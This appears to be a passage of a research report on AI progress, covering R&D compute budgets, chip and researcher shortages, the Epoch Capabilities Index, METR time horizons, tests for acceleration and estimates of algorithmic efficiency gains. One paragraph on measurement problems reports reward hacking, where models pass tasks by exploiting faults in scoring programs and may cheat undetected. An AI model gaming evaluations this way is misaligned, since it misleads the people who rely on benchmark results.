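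Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies. MiniMax spent about 23% of its research compute budget on final runs and Z.ai about 12%, compared with about 10% at OpenAI. The Chinese companies' research budgets are more reliable because the companies disclosed them when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, but Denain and Wu still had to estimate the cost of the final runs. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

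The training compute of released models therefore reflects only a small part of what the money buys. A company can do much more research while its final training runs stay the same size, as OpenAI apparently did in 2025. It can also buy many more chips and use most of them to serve customers, in which case its capex would rise quickly without much more research.

### Scarce researchers and scarce chips

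The money companies spend on research may buy less of it than they expect. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, studied US government spending on research and development, most of which pays salaries. Because the supply of scientists and engineers responds only weakly to higher pay, a significant part of increases in government spending went into higher wages, especially for defence-related specialists such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effect of such spending might be 30 to 50% too high. If so, an increase that seemed to buy $100 of extra research really bought $67 to $77 worth. The higher wages also made research more expensive for companies that received no government money.

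The same mechanism applies to private money, because it depends on the shortage of researchers, not on who pays them. Suppose AI companies double their total spending on researchers, but the number of qualified people grows by only 30%. Average pay then rises by 54%, and research effort grows by 30% instead of 100%. A single company can double its staff by hiring from its rivals, but that doesn't increase the total number of researchers in the field.

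Goolsbee's percentages come from a different period and a different kind of research, so they don't directly apply to AI. Shortages also ease as people retrain. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Many of them do not do research, but this growth would have been impossible if the supply of people were fixed.

Chips differ from researchers because engineers keep improving them. Their performance per dollar rose by 49% a year even while companies were competing for them, so computing can keep getting cheaper during a shortage, though prices may fall more slowly or buyers may have to wait. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in making AI chips in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data quickly, and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Spending more on processors alone would have produced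 few extra AI chips until suppliers could make more of both.

### Will growth slow?

Electricity shortages already hold back some projects. Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft had $80 billion of Azure orders it could not fill because it lacked power. 80,000 Hours calculates that, at current chip sales, AI would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and that another tenfold increase by 2030 would raise this to 40% or more. That growth would require many new power plants, which need permits and take time to build. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it.

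Chip factories may be a harder limit. Nearly all leading AI chips come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, and AI already takes about half of its most advanced capacity. Until now, AI chip production could grow faster than the industry by displacing phone chips. Once AI's share of capacity doubles, further growth would depend on how fast TSMC can build factories, which need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. 80,000 Hours describes a pessimistic case in which ASML's output limits growth in world chip production to 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, training compute would then grow by about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. The counterargument is that TSMC invested only $150 billion over the past five years and could invest far more if AI were earning trillions.

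Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 40% a year since 2020. Epoch AI credits longer runs with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. At the rates measured since 2020, their share is closer to a fifth. A run that lasts too long wastes money, because a company that started later with better chips and methods could overtake it. Epoch AI puts the useful maximum at about nine months and expects the longest runs to reach it around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, companies would have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

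Leading AI companies have so far increased their computing power faster than the total supply of AI chips has grown by taking a larger share of that supply. If a company's computing power grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year, so a company that started with 10% would have 80% after three years. Epoch AI points out that once these companies hold a large share, their growth will depend on growth in the total supply. Making that supply grow faster would require dramatic economic changes, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

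Capital spending has overtaken operating cash flow at some of the largest companies sooner than past trends suggested. Epoch AI extended those trends in June 2026 and projected that the five largest companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of that year. It expected Alphabet to reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Both reached it in the third quarter of 2026, as did Amazon, although a single quarter may be unusual. All five companies were still profitable when Epoch AI made its projection, so they can borrow, but growth that depends on borrowing also depends on lenders' confidence in AI.

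Forecasters disagree about how soon these limits will matter. 80,000 Hours reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects compute growth to slow gradually after 2028. *Trends in AI* describes the growth in training compute, costs and data centres as likely to continue through 2030. The companies plan to spend more. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year.

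But $1 trillion would be about 37% more than their plans for 2026, roughly half the recent growth rate. Growth of 70% would require about $1.24 trillion. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres, plans to raise its own investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027. Including SpaceX brings the five companies' combined growth rate to about 56%, so spending could reach a record while growing more slowly than before.

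## Whether measured AI capabilities have sped up

To tell whether AI progress has sped up, researchers need a measure of capabilities that covers several years. The two main measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before, but it is harder to say how much faster or whether the pace is still increasing.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

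A single benchmark covers too narrow a range of difficulty to show a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense.

Their method, which Epoch AI uses for its index, assumes that scores follow a logistic curve, a type of S-curve:

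score = σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α measures how quickly scores rise with capability. It is large if all the questions are about equally hard.

Suppose α is 1 and the best model improves by one unit a year, starting three units below the benchmark's difficulty. Its yearly scores are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The model improves steadily, but its scores seem to accelerate for three years and then slow down for three.

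Ho and colleagues used a program to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that most closely reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. If several models took both an easy test and a hard one, their scores show how much the tests differ in difficulty, so an old model that took only the easy test can be compared with a new one that took only the hard test.

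Only differences between scores on the resulting scale are meaningful, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150.

The calculation uses no dates, so it doesn't force the scores to rise in a straight line. But it reduces each model's abilities to one number. Anthropic's models, for example, do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Scores also shift when Epoch AI adds data. In its analysis of models released up to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In its September 2026 data, Gemini 3 Pro is a quarter of a point behind.

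### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals to do most of its tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve:

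chance of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

METR first measured the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 27 minutes, roughly the same as older models. The time horizon is about 11 times that length, and because the curve is symmetrical, the predicted success rate falls to 20% at a length another 11 times greater, or about 52 hours. METR's original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so METR could not check that prediction.

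METR measures time horizons on self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, and it compares the models with someone who is new to the project. A five-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do whatever a professional does in five hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that growth might have been faster since 2024. METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The table shows the doubling time for each task set and each selection of models.

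| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with original values for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On both sets of tasks, the doubling time is shorter for later models, as one would expect if growth had sped up. But the estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. The revision lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. These changes alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

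### A bend in 2024

Epoch AI tested whether growth in the ECI had changed pace by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines met, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

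A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using criteria that penalise the extra flexibility. One of these favours the bent line by odds of 5.7 to 1, which would make someone who started at even odds about 85% confident of a bend. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Applied to METR's time horizons, the same method finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smoothly steepening curve, so this test can't show that the change was sudden.

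Ho and colleagues used a similar method on an earlier version of the index and also found a bend in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. This was just short of the twofold speed-up they had set as the threshold for a detection. When they ran the method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the amount of noise and the length of the record. The method usually detected a genuine doubling within two or three months, whereas a single noisy series might need several years. Because it raises so many false alarms, though, it can only suggest when an acceleration may have occurred.

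The date of the bend is also a little puzzling, because it precedes the release of the first reasoning models, which are the obvious cause. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the bend and outside Epoch AI's 90% interval for its date, which ends in August.

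The method may explain the gap, because it requires the two lines to meet. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the day of OpenAI's release, the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the other. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, when there were no reasoning models. So if progress jumped in September and then continued at a faster rate, a method that doesn't allow jumps would tend to place the change months too early. Alternatively, developers may already have been using more reinforcement learning before September.

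### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) uses a more demanding test. It compares possible trends by how well they predict the capabilities of later models, since a flexible curve can fit old data closely and still make poor forecasts.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The slowest-growing curve was a single straight line. Two others were a line with one possible break and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models. The other five steepen smoothly, and the fastest-growing, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a definite date.

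The procedure is called expanding-window validation:

1. Fit each curve using only the models released up to an early date, such as June 2024 for the ECI.
2. Use the curve to predict the scores of later models.
3. Measure the errors. Epoch AI chose in advance to focus on predictions up to six months ahead.
4. Add the next model to the data, fit every curve again and make new predictions.
5. Repeat until no later models are left, then compare the curves' average errors.

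A simplified example shows what happens to a straight line when the pace rises. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record-holder in June 2024, scores 130.0. A line through both rises by 3 points a year. It predicts 130.7 for o1-mini that September and 131.5 for o1 in December, but their scores were 136.6 and 142.7. Squaring the two errors, averaging them and taking the square root gives a typical error of about 9 points. Now add o1-mini to the data and draw the line from GPT-4 to o1-mini instead. It rises by 7 points a year and predicts 138.5 for o1, which is closer but still more than 4 points too low. (Epoch AI fitted its lines to all the record-holders, not only two of them.)

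On three of the measures, all except WeirdML V2, a single straight line did worse than curves that speed up. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the smoothly steepening curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact shape of the acceleration. Its conclusions held up under four different ways of preparing the data.

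The people who chose to separate reasoning from non-reasoning models already knew that reasoning models had done well, so the predictions were less blind than the procedure suggests. The division is also imprecise, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute within the same few months.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training models for such conditions. If that is why no acceleration appeared, the acceleration seen elsewhere is limited to the kinds of work developers have trained for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change of slope.

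### One break followed by a steady line

The table below helps show whether progress has continued to accelerate since 2024. The ECI scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, except for the last model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose score of 167 comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The points per year are the gain in score divided by the number of years between the two releases.

| Period | First model | Last model | Points per year |
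|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | GPT-4 (126.2) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 3.0 |
| September 2024 to August 2025 | o1-mini (136.6) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 14.8 |
| August 2025 to September 2026 | GPT-5 (150.0) | GPT-6 Astra (167) | 15.8 |

The second and third rates are nearly equal, which suggests a single break followed by steady progress. Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion using all the record-holders up to June 2026, finding that the record has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models. Extending that line to 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, gives a score of 165.3, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra's score is a little above the line and well inside the interval.

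The speed before the break is much less certain. The table gives 3 points a year because the record rose very little in the year after GPT-4. Epoch AI gets 6 when it fits a line to non-reasoning models released up to February 2025, and it got 8.3 in an earlier analysis that included models from 2021 and 2022. Progress therefore became about two to five times as fast, depending on the starting point. The lower estimates of this speedup are more reliable, because starting from an outstanding model makes the months after it look slow.

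The choice of period affects the later comparison too. The table's periods all leave out the 6.6-point jump between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. Starting the second period at Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises its rate to 17.7 points a year, and progress since GPT-5 then looks slightly slower than before. The scores are also too uncertain to show a small change. Claude Fable 5, the record-holder in June 2026, has a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, so the rate from GPT-5 to that point could have been anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year.

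The ECI and METR's time horizons give similar estimates of the speed-up. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well. By their conversion, one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points, so a rise of 6 points a year is a doubling about every nine months, and 14 points a year is a doubling about every four months. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because they fitted the conversion to METR's own results and both measures rely heavily on coding and similar tasks.

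All of this concerns publicly available models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR investigated Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models now improve nearly twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they did up to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model could still explain the data from released models alone. The case for a second acceleration therefore depends heavily on unreleased models.

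### The S-curve alternative

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data are also compatible with a coming plateau. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, the last of them from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. The curve fitted those models more closely than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

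The way they compare errors favours their curve, as they partly acknowledge. They measured errors on the time horizon itself, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithm. GPT-2's time horizon is only a few seconds, so on their scale an estimate for it could be wrong by a factor of ten without noticeably changing the total error. The few models from 2025 largely determine the result.

METR objects more generally to fitting logistic curves. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

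The single S-curve implies a ceiling on time horizons that later models can test. The ceiling of a logistic curve is exactly twice its height at the inflection, which here falls in June 2025. Record time horizons on METR's original tasks were then about 100 minutes, between o3's 94 in April and Grok 4's 109 in July, so the ceiling is about 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model that Ge and colleagues used, and METR first estimated its time horizon at 289 minutes (about 4.8 hours). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate of its time horizon as 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, later completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they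 trust it*.

These later results come from METR's revised tasks, on which recent models do better than on the original ones. Raising the ceiling by 55%, as METR did with its estimate for GPT-5, gives just over five hours. That is at the very bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 and less than a third of the length of the tasks Mythos Preview completed, so the single curve with an inflection in June 2025 is almost certainly wrong.

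Ge and colleagues' main argument doesn't depend on that curve, however. They suggest that AI capability is the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve. As one levels off, the next takes over, much as Kurzweil described for computing hardware. They prove a theorem about a simplified version:

f(x) = σ(x − a) · σ(x − 2a) · … · σ(x − ka)

Here x is time, k is the number of technologies and a is the interval between their inflections, which must be at least 2. Each factor grows about 2.7-fold (e-fold) per unit of time well before its inflection and hardly grows well afterwards. With three technologies, the product therefore grows 20-fold per unit of time at first, then about 7-fold, then 2.7-fold, and then barely at all. From the last inflection onwards, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

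This simplified version can't explain what happened in 2024. In it, the percentage growth rate can only fall, so the doubling time can only get longer, whereas METR's doubling times got shorter. The two-part model that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data doesn't have this problem:

time horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Both parts follow S-curves, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training, so the expression in brackets equals 1 for those models. The expression can rise quickly once reasoning models appear. Ge and colleagues estimate that the base part reached its inflection point in November 2024 and that the reasoning part would reach its own in June 2026.

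METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview don't refute this model, because both came before the second inflection. The two-part forecast stays close to METR's seven-month doubling until about July 2026, then begins to flatten. Both forecasts were somewhat low for early 2026, but the measurements were too noisy for this to be strong evidence against either.

The ECI provides an early check on what happened next. A logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point. GPT-6 Astra scored about 4.5 points more in September than Claude Fable 5 had in June, which is about one doubling of the time horizon by Ho and colleagues' conversion. If that is right, much of the growth the two-part model still allowed happened within three months. This check is rough because the conversion comes from older models and the base part may also have had a little room left to grow.

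If growth continues, Ge and colleagues could add a third S-curve for whatever new method made it possible, so their model makes no testable forecast until someone commits to a date for the slowdown. They say that exponential progress needs further breakthroughs and that their analysis can't show whether these will come. Their argument is still a good reason not to treat a few years of exponential growth as a law.

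### Problems with the measurements

METR's estimates for the newest models depend on very few tasks. Its revised set has only 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more, and METR measured how long people needed for five of them and estimated the rest. If it had overestimated the difficulty of the long tasks by a factor of two, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would fall from 12 hours to about 6, while GPT-5's would barely change. More than half of the apparent growth between those two models, counted in doublings, would disappear.

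The wide intervals also make it hard to tell one doubling time from another. METR's revised estimate for GPT-5 was 3.6 hours in August 2025. From that starting point, a doubling time of 196 days gives 6.8 hours by the release of Claude Opus 4.6 six months later, 131 days gives 9.3 hours and 89 days gives 14.7 hours. All three are inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may be only a statistical artefact.

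METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model solves almost every task, METR can't tell how much better it is, which can hide an acceleration as easily as create the appearance of one. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical procedure that had affected its published estimates. The software that connects a model to the tasks also affects the results. On the same tasks, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 122 minutes with its old software and 164 minutes with its new software, although differences that large can occur by chance.

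Some models get a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches the results for suspicious runs, which several people then check and rescore where necessary. It also removed or changed tasks that made cheating easy. If newer models are better at cheating undetected, their measured time horizons will be too high and growth will look faster than it is.

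A more serious problem is that developers aim their work at the skills that benchmarks measure. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's April study consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, as reinforcement learning requires. Models may have improved much less at work that is harder to score, such as deciding which problem a team should tackle next.

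The evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving cars and the use of ordinary computer programs, but the time horizons were very different and the data were less reliable. METR also reports that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a stronger criticism, using data from inside OpenAI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than people had forecast from METR's trend. Four months is a short period, but the tasks were work the company wanted done, so this evidence is more relevant to AGI than another benchmark.

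More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, because the model with the highest score often has a favourable measurement error. If five equally good models are released at about the same time and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will on average be 2.3 points too high. With ten such models, it will be 3.1 points too high. Doubling the number of models therefore produces a one-time increase of less than a point, which is far too little to explain annual gains rising from 6 to 14 points. Epoch AI also found that its conclusions held when it filled in the periods between releases with a smooth line, so that a busier release schedule wouldn't count as faster progress.

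Finally, the acceleration may have been real but temporary. Raising post-training's share of training compute from about 1%, which was typical until 2024, to half is a fiftyfold increase that requires no growth in the total budget, but a developer can only do it once. If 80,000 Hours is right that reinforcement learning already uses most training compute, this source of improvement is nearly exhausted, and progress should slow unless something else replaces it.

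The ECI showed no such slowdown by September 2026, but one would take time to appear. If the record rose by only 6 points a year after GPT-6 Astra, as it did for non-reasoning models, and the lower edge of Epoch AI's 90% interval kept rising at its current rate, the record would not fall below that edge until around the middle of 2027.

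## How much of the gain comes from computing and how much from better methods

Measured capabilities improved faster in 2024, but training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, so bigger training runs can't fully explain the speedup. To estimate how much of the gain comes from other sources, researchers use growth accounting, a technique economists developed to explain national output. Economists measure growth in capital and labour, calculate how much extra output it should bring, and credit the remainder to better technology. The remainder also includes the effects of any inputs they didn't measure.

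### The accounting method

For AI, researchers fit each model's performance to its training compute and its release date. If newer models do better than older ones with the same compute, they read this effect of the date as better methods. Ho and colleagues used a simple version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI:

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute.

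Compute has grown over time, so a simple fit can hardly separate its effect from that of the date. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k for each of three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a family, Meta used the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168.

On the original scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. Fivefold annual growth in compute should add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year. That leaves 0.28 units, about half the total, for better methods. The paper's direct estimate of the methods' contribution is 0.297 units a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, developers needed about a sixth of the training compute each year to reach the same capability as the year before.

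The sixfold figure depends heavily on k. The LLaMA 2 models, with a k of 0.20, give a fourfold yearly improvement, and the LLaMA 3.1 models, with a k of 0.12, give a twentyfold one. A lower k raises the estimate because less of the gain is attributed to compute and more to methods, and because each unit of gain attributed to methods corresponds to more compute. Across the three families, the estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Methods contributed between 0.1 and 0.5 capability units a year, or between a fifth and nine tenths of the total.

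### The record from 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate covers an earlier period. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 language models published up to 2023. They measured performance by loss, which is high when a model predicts the next word of a text badly, and fitted a more detailed equation:

loss = A / (N · e^(n·t))^α + B / (D · e^(d·t))^β

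N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training text, and t is time in years. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. The rates n and d describe how quickly better methods get more out of each weight and each word of text. For example, if n were 0.5, a model would get as much from its weights as a model from a year earlier would get from 65% more weights. The other letters are constants fitted to the data.

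The researchers compared about 90 variants of this equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting it from the rest. In their preferred variant, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of nearly three each year. They also split the data at different years between 2016 and 2020 and found no strong evidence that methods had begun to improve much faster, though they had too little data to detect a modest change.

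If this rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Actual compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. In powers of ten, methods contributed 4.3 and compute 6, so compute supplied 58% of the growth in effective compute.

In another of the study's calculations, which measures improvement in the loss itself, compute accounts for 60% to 95% of the gain. The calculation uses Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. Methods account for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 model to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues think the share from methods fell because developers began to buy compute much faster, not because methods were improving more slowly.

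The figure of a 22,000-fold saving comes from extending a trend. No model in the data achieved even a 10,000-fold saving over an older one.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised the more basic problem that the equation treats all developers at a given date as equally skilled. If the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, the fit will attribute some of their skill to compute and understate the improvement in methods. If they use less compute than others, the fit will overstate it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the lead researchers on the 2024 study, accepts that methods might have improved at as little as a ninth of the estimated rate.

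Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet at image recognition fell 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* warns that this figure may greatly underestimate the gain from better methods, because researchers can measure savings only after somebody has reached a capability. The methods that first made the capability possible may have saved an enormous amount of compute, but nobody ran the older methods at the scale needed to find out.

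### Newer estimates and why they differ

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has published a much higher figure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after one developer has reached it. It tracks, over time, the lowest training compute used to reach each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

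Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) got a lower figure in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* by applying growth accounting to METR's time horizons. The table's ranges for this paper and the 2024 study are converted from their published intervals.

| Estimate | Period of the models | Measure of performance | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 study | 2012–2023 | Predicting text | about 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
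| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Time horizon | 3.5x | 1.9x to 37x |
| Ho and colleagues, Rosetta Stone paper | 2023–2025 | Score from many benchmarks | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis index | 16x (median) or 57x (weighted average) | 2x to 200x, around an overall guess of 20x |

Some of the difference comes from what each study counts as a method. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, while the others include some of the gains from reasoning training. Developers also focus more on improving benchmark results than on predicting old collections of text.

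The largest difference is that a developer who follows others knows the goal is reachable, can read about some of the methods, and can train a small model on a larger one's answers. The first developer to reach the goal has none of these advantages. MIRI's figure is therefore relevant to how fast a capability spreads, but it can't show how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing.

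MIRI's estimate is also sensitive to a few models. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the yearly rates at different score levels range from twofold to about 30,000-fold. Leaving out the 30,000-fold level would lower the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold but hardly change the median.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, dominated the result. Many people believe that their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model looks like a great improvement on them. When MIRI's researcher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah withdrew the objection, but still thought the method unreliable because its results vary so much.

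Shah also pointed out that training compute has become a worse measure of the total compute a model uses, because a reasoning model may need less training than an older model to reach the same score but more compute for every answer. He still agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up. He predicted that the compute needed to reach a score of 65 would fall about 13-fold in the year from September 2025, close to MIRI's guess of 20-fold.

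Epoch AI's best guess is that methods become ten times more efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times, but it also explains why this is hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out almost six years apart. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

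### Experiments that remove one innovation at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing factor by running ablations, experiments that change one component of a model at a time. They trained small language models and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The components included the rule for adjusting the weights during training and the method for representing word order.

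Most of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network language researchers commonly used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The researchers then included estimates from other research for improvements they hadn't tested: about 2-fold for networks that use only some of their weights at a time, 3-fold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. This brought the total to about 76-fold. The 2024 study's figure of 22,000-fold is nearly 300 times as large.

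They explain this by proposing that some innovations save more compute at larger scales. They trained LSTMs and transformers, the design that has since replaced them, at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy level of loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extended the two curves to runs of about 10²² operations, the size that the trend among notable models had reached by 2023, to estimate a 352-fold gain from LSTMs to early transformers.

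The other innovation that depended on scale was a better way to divide a compute budget. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more training text. In 2022, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Following the earlier advice wastes little compute on a small model but more on a large one, and correcting it gave a gain of about 3.7-fold in runs of about 10²² operations. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The two innovations that depended on scale contribute 88% of it, counted in powers of ten.

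The gain from a better method can grow without any new discovery. Suppose that halving a model's error takes 100 times more compute with an old method and 50 times more with a new one, and that both methods start with the same error and the same compute. After one halving, the new method needs half as much compute as the old one. After three, it needs an eighth as much (125,000 times the starting amount instead of a million). Someone measuring efficiency against the old method would record steady progress, even though nobody had invented anything since the new method appeared.

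The measured rate of improvement therefore depends on which models are used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use only some of their weights at a time. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout.

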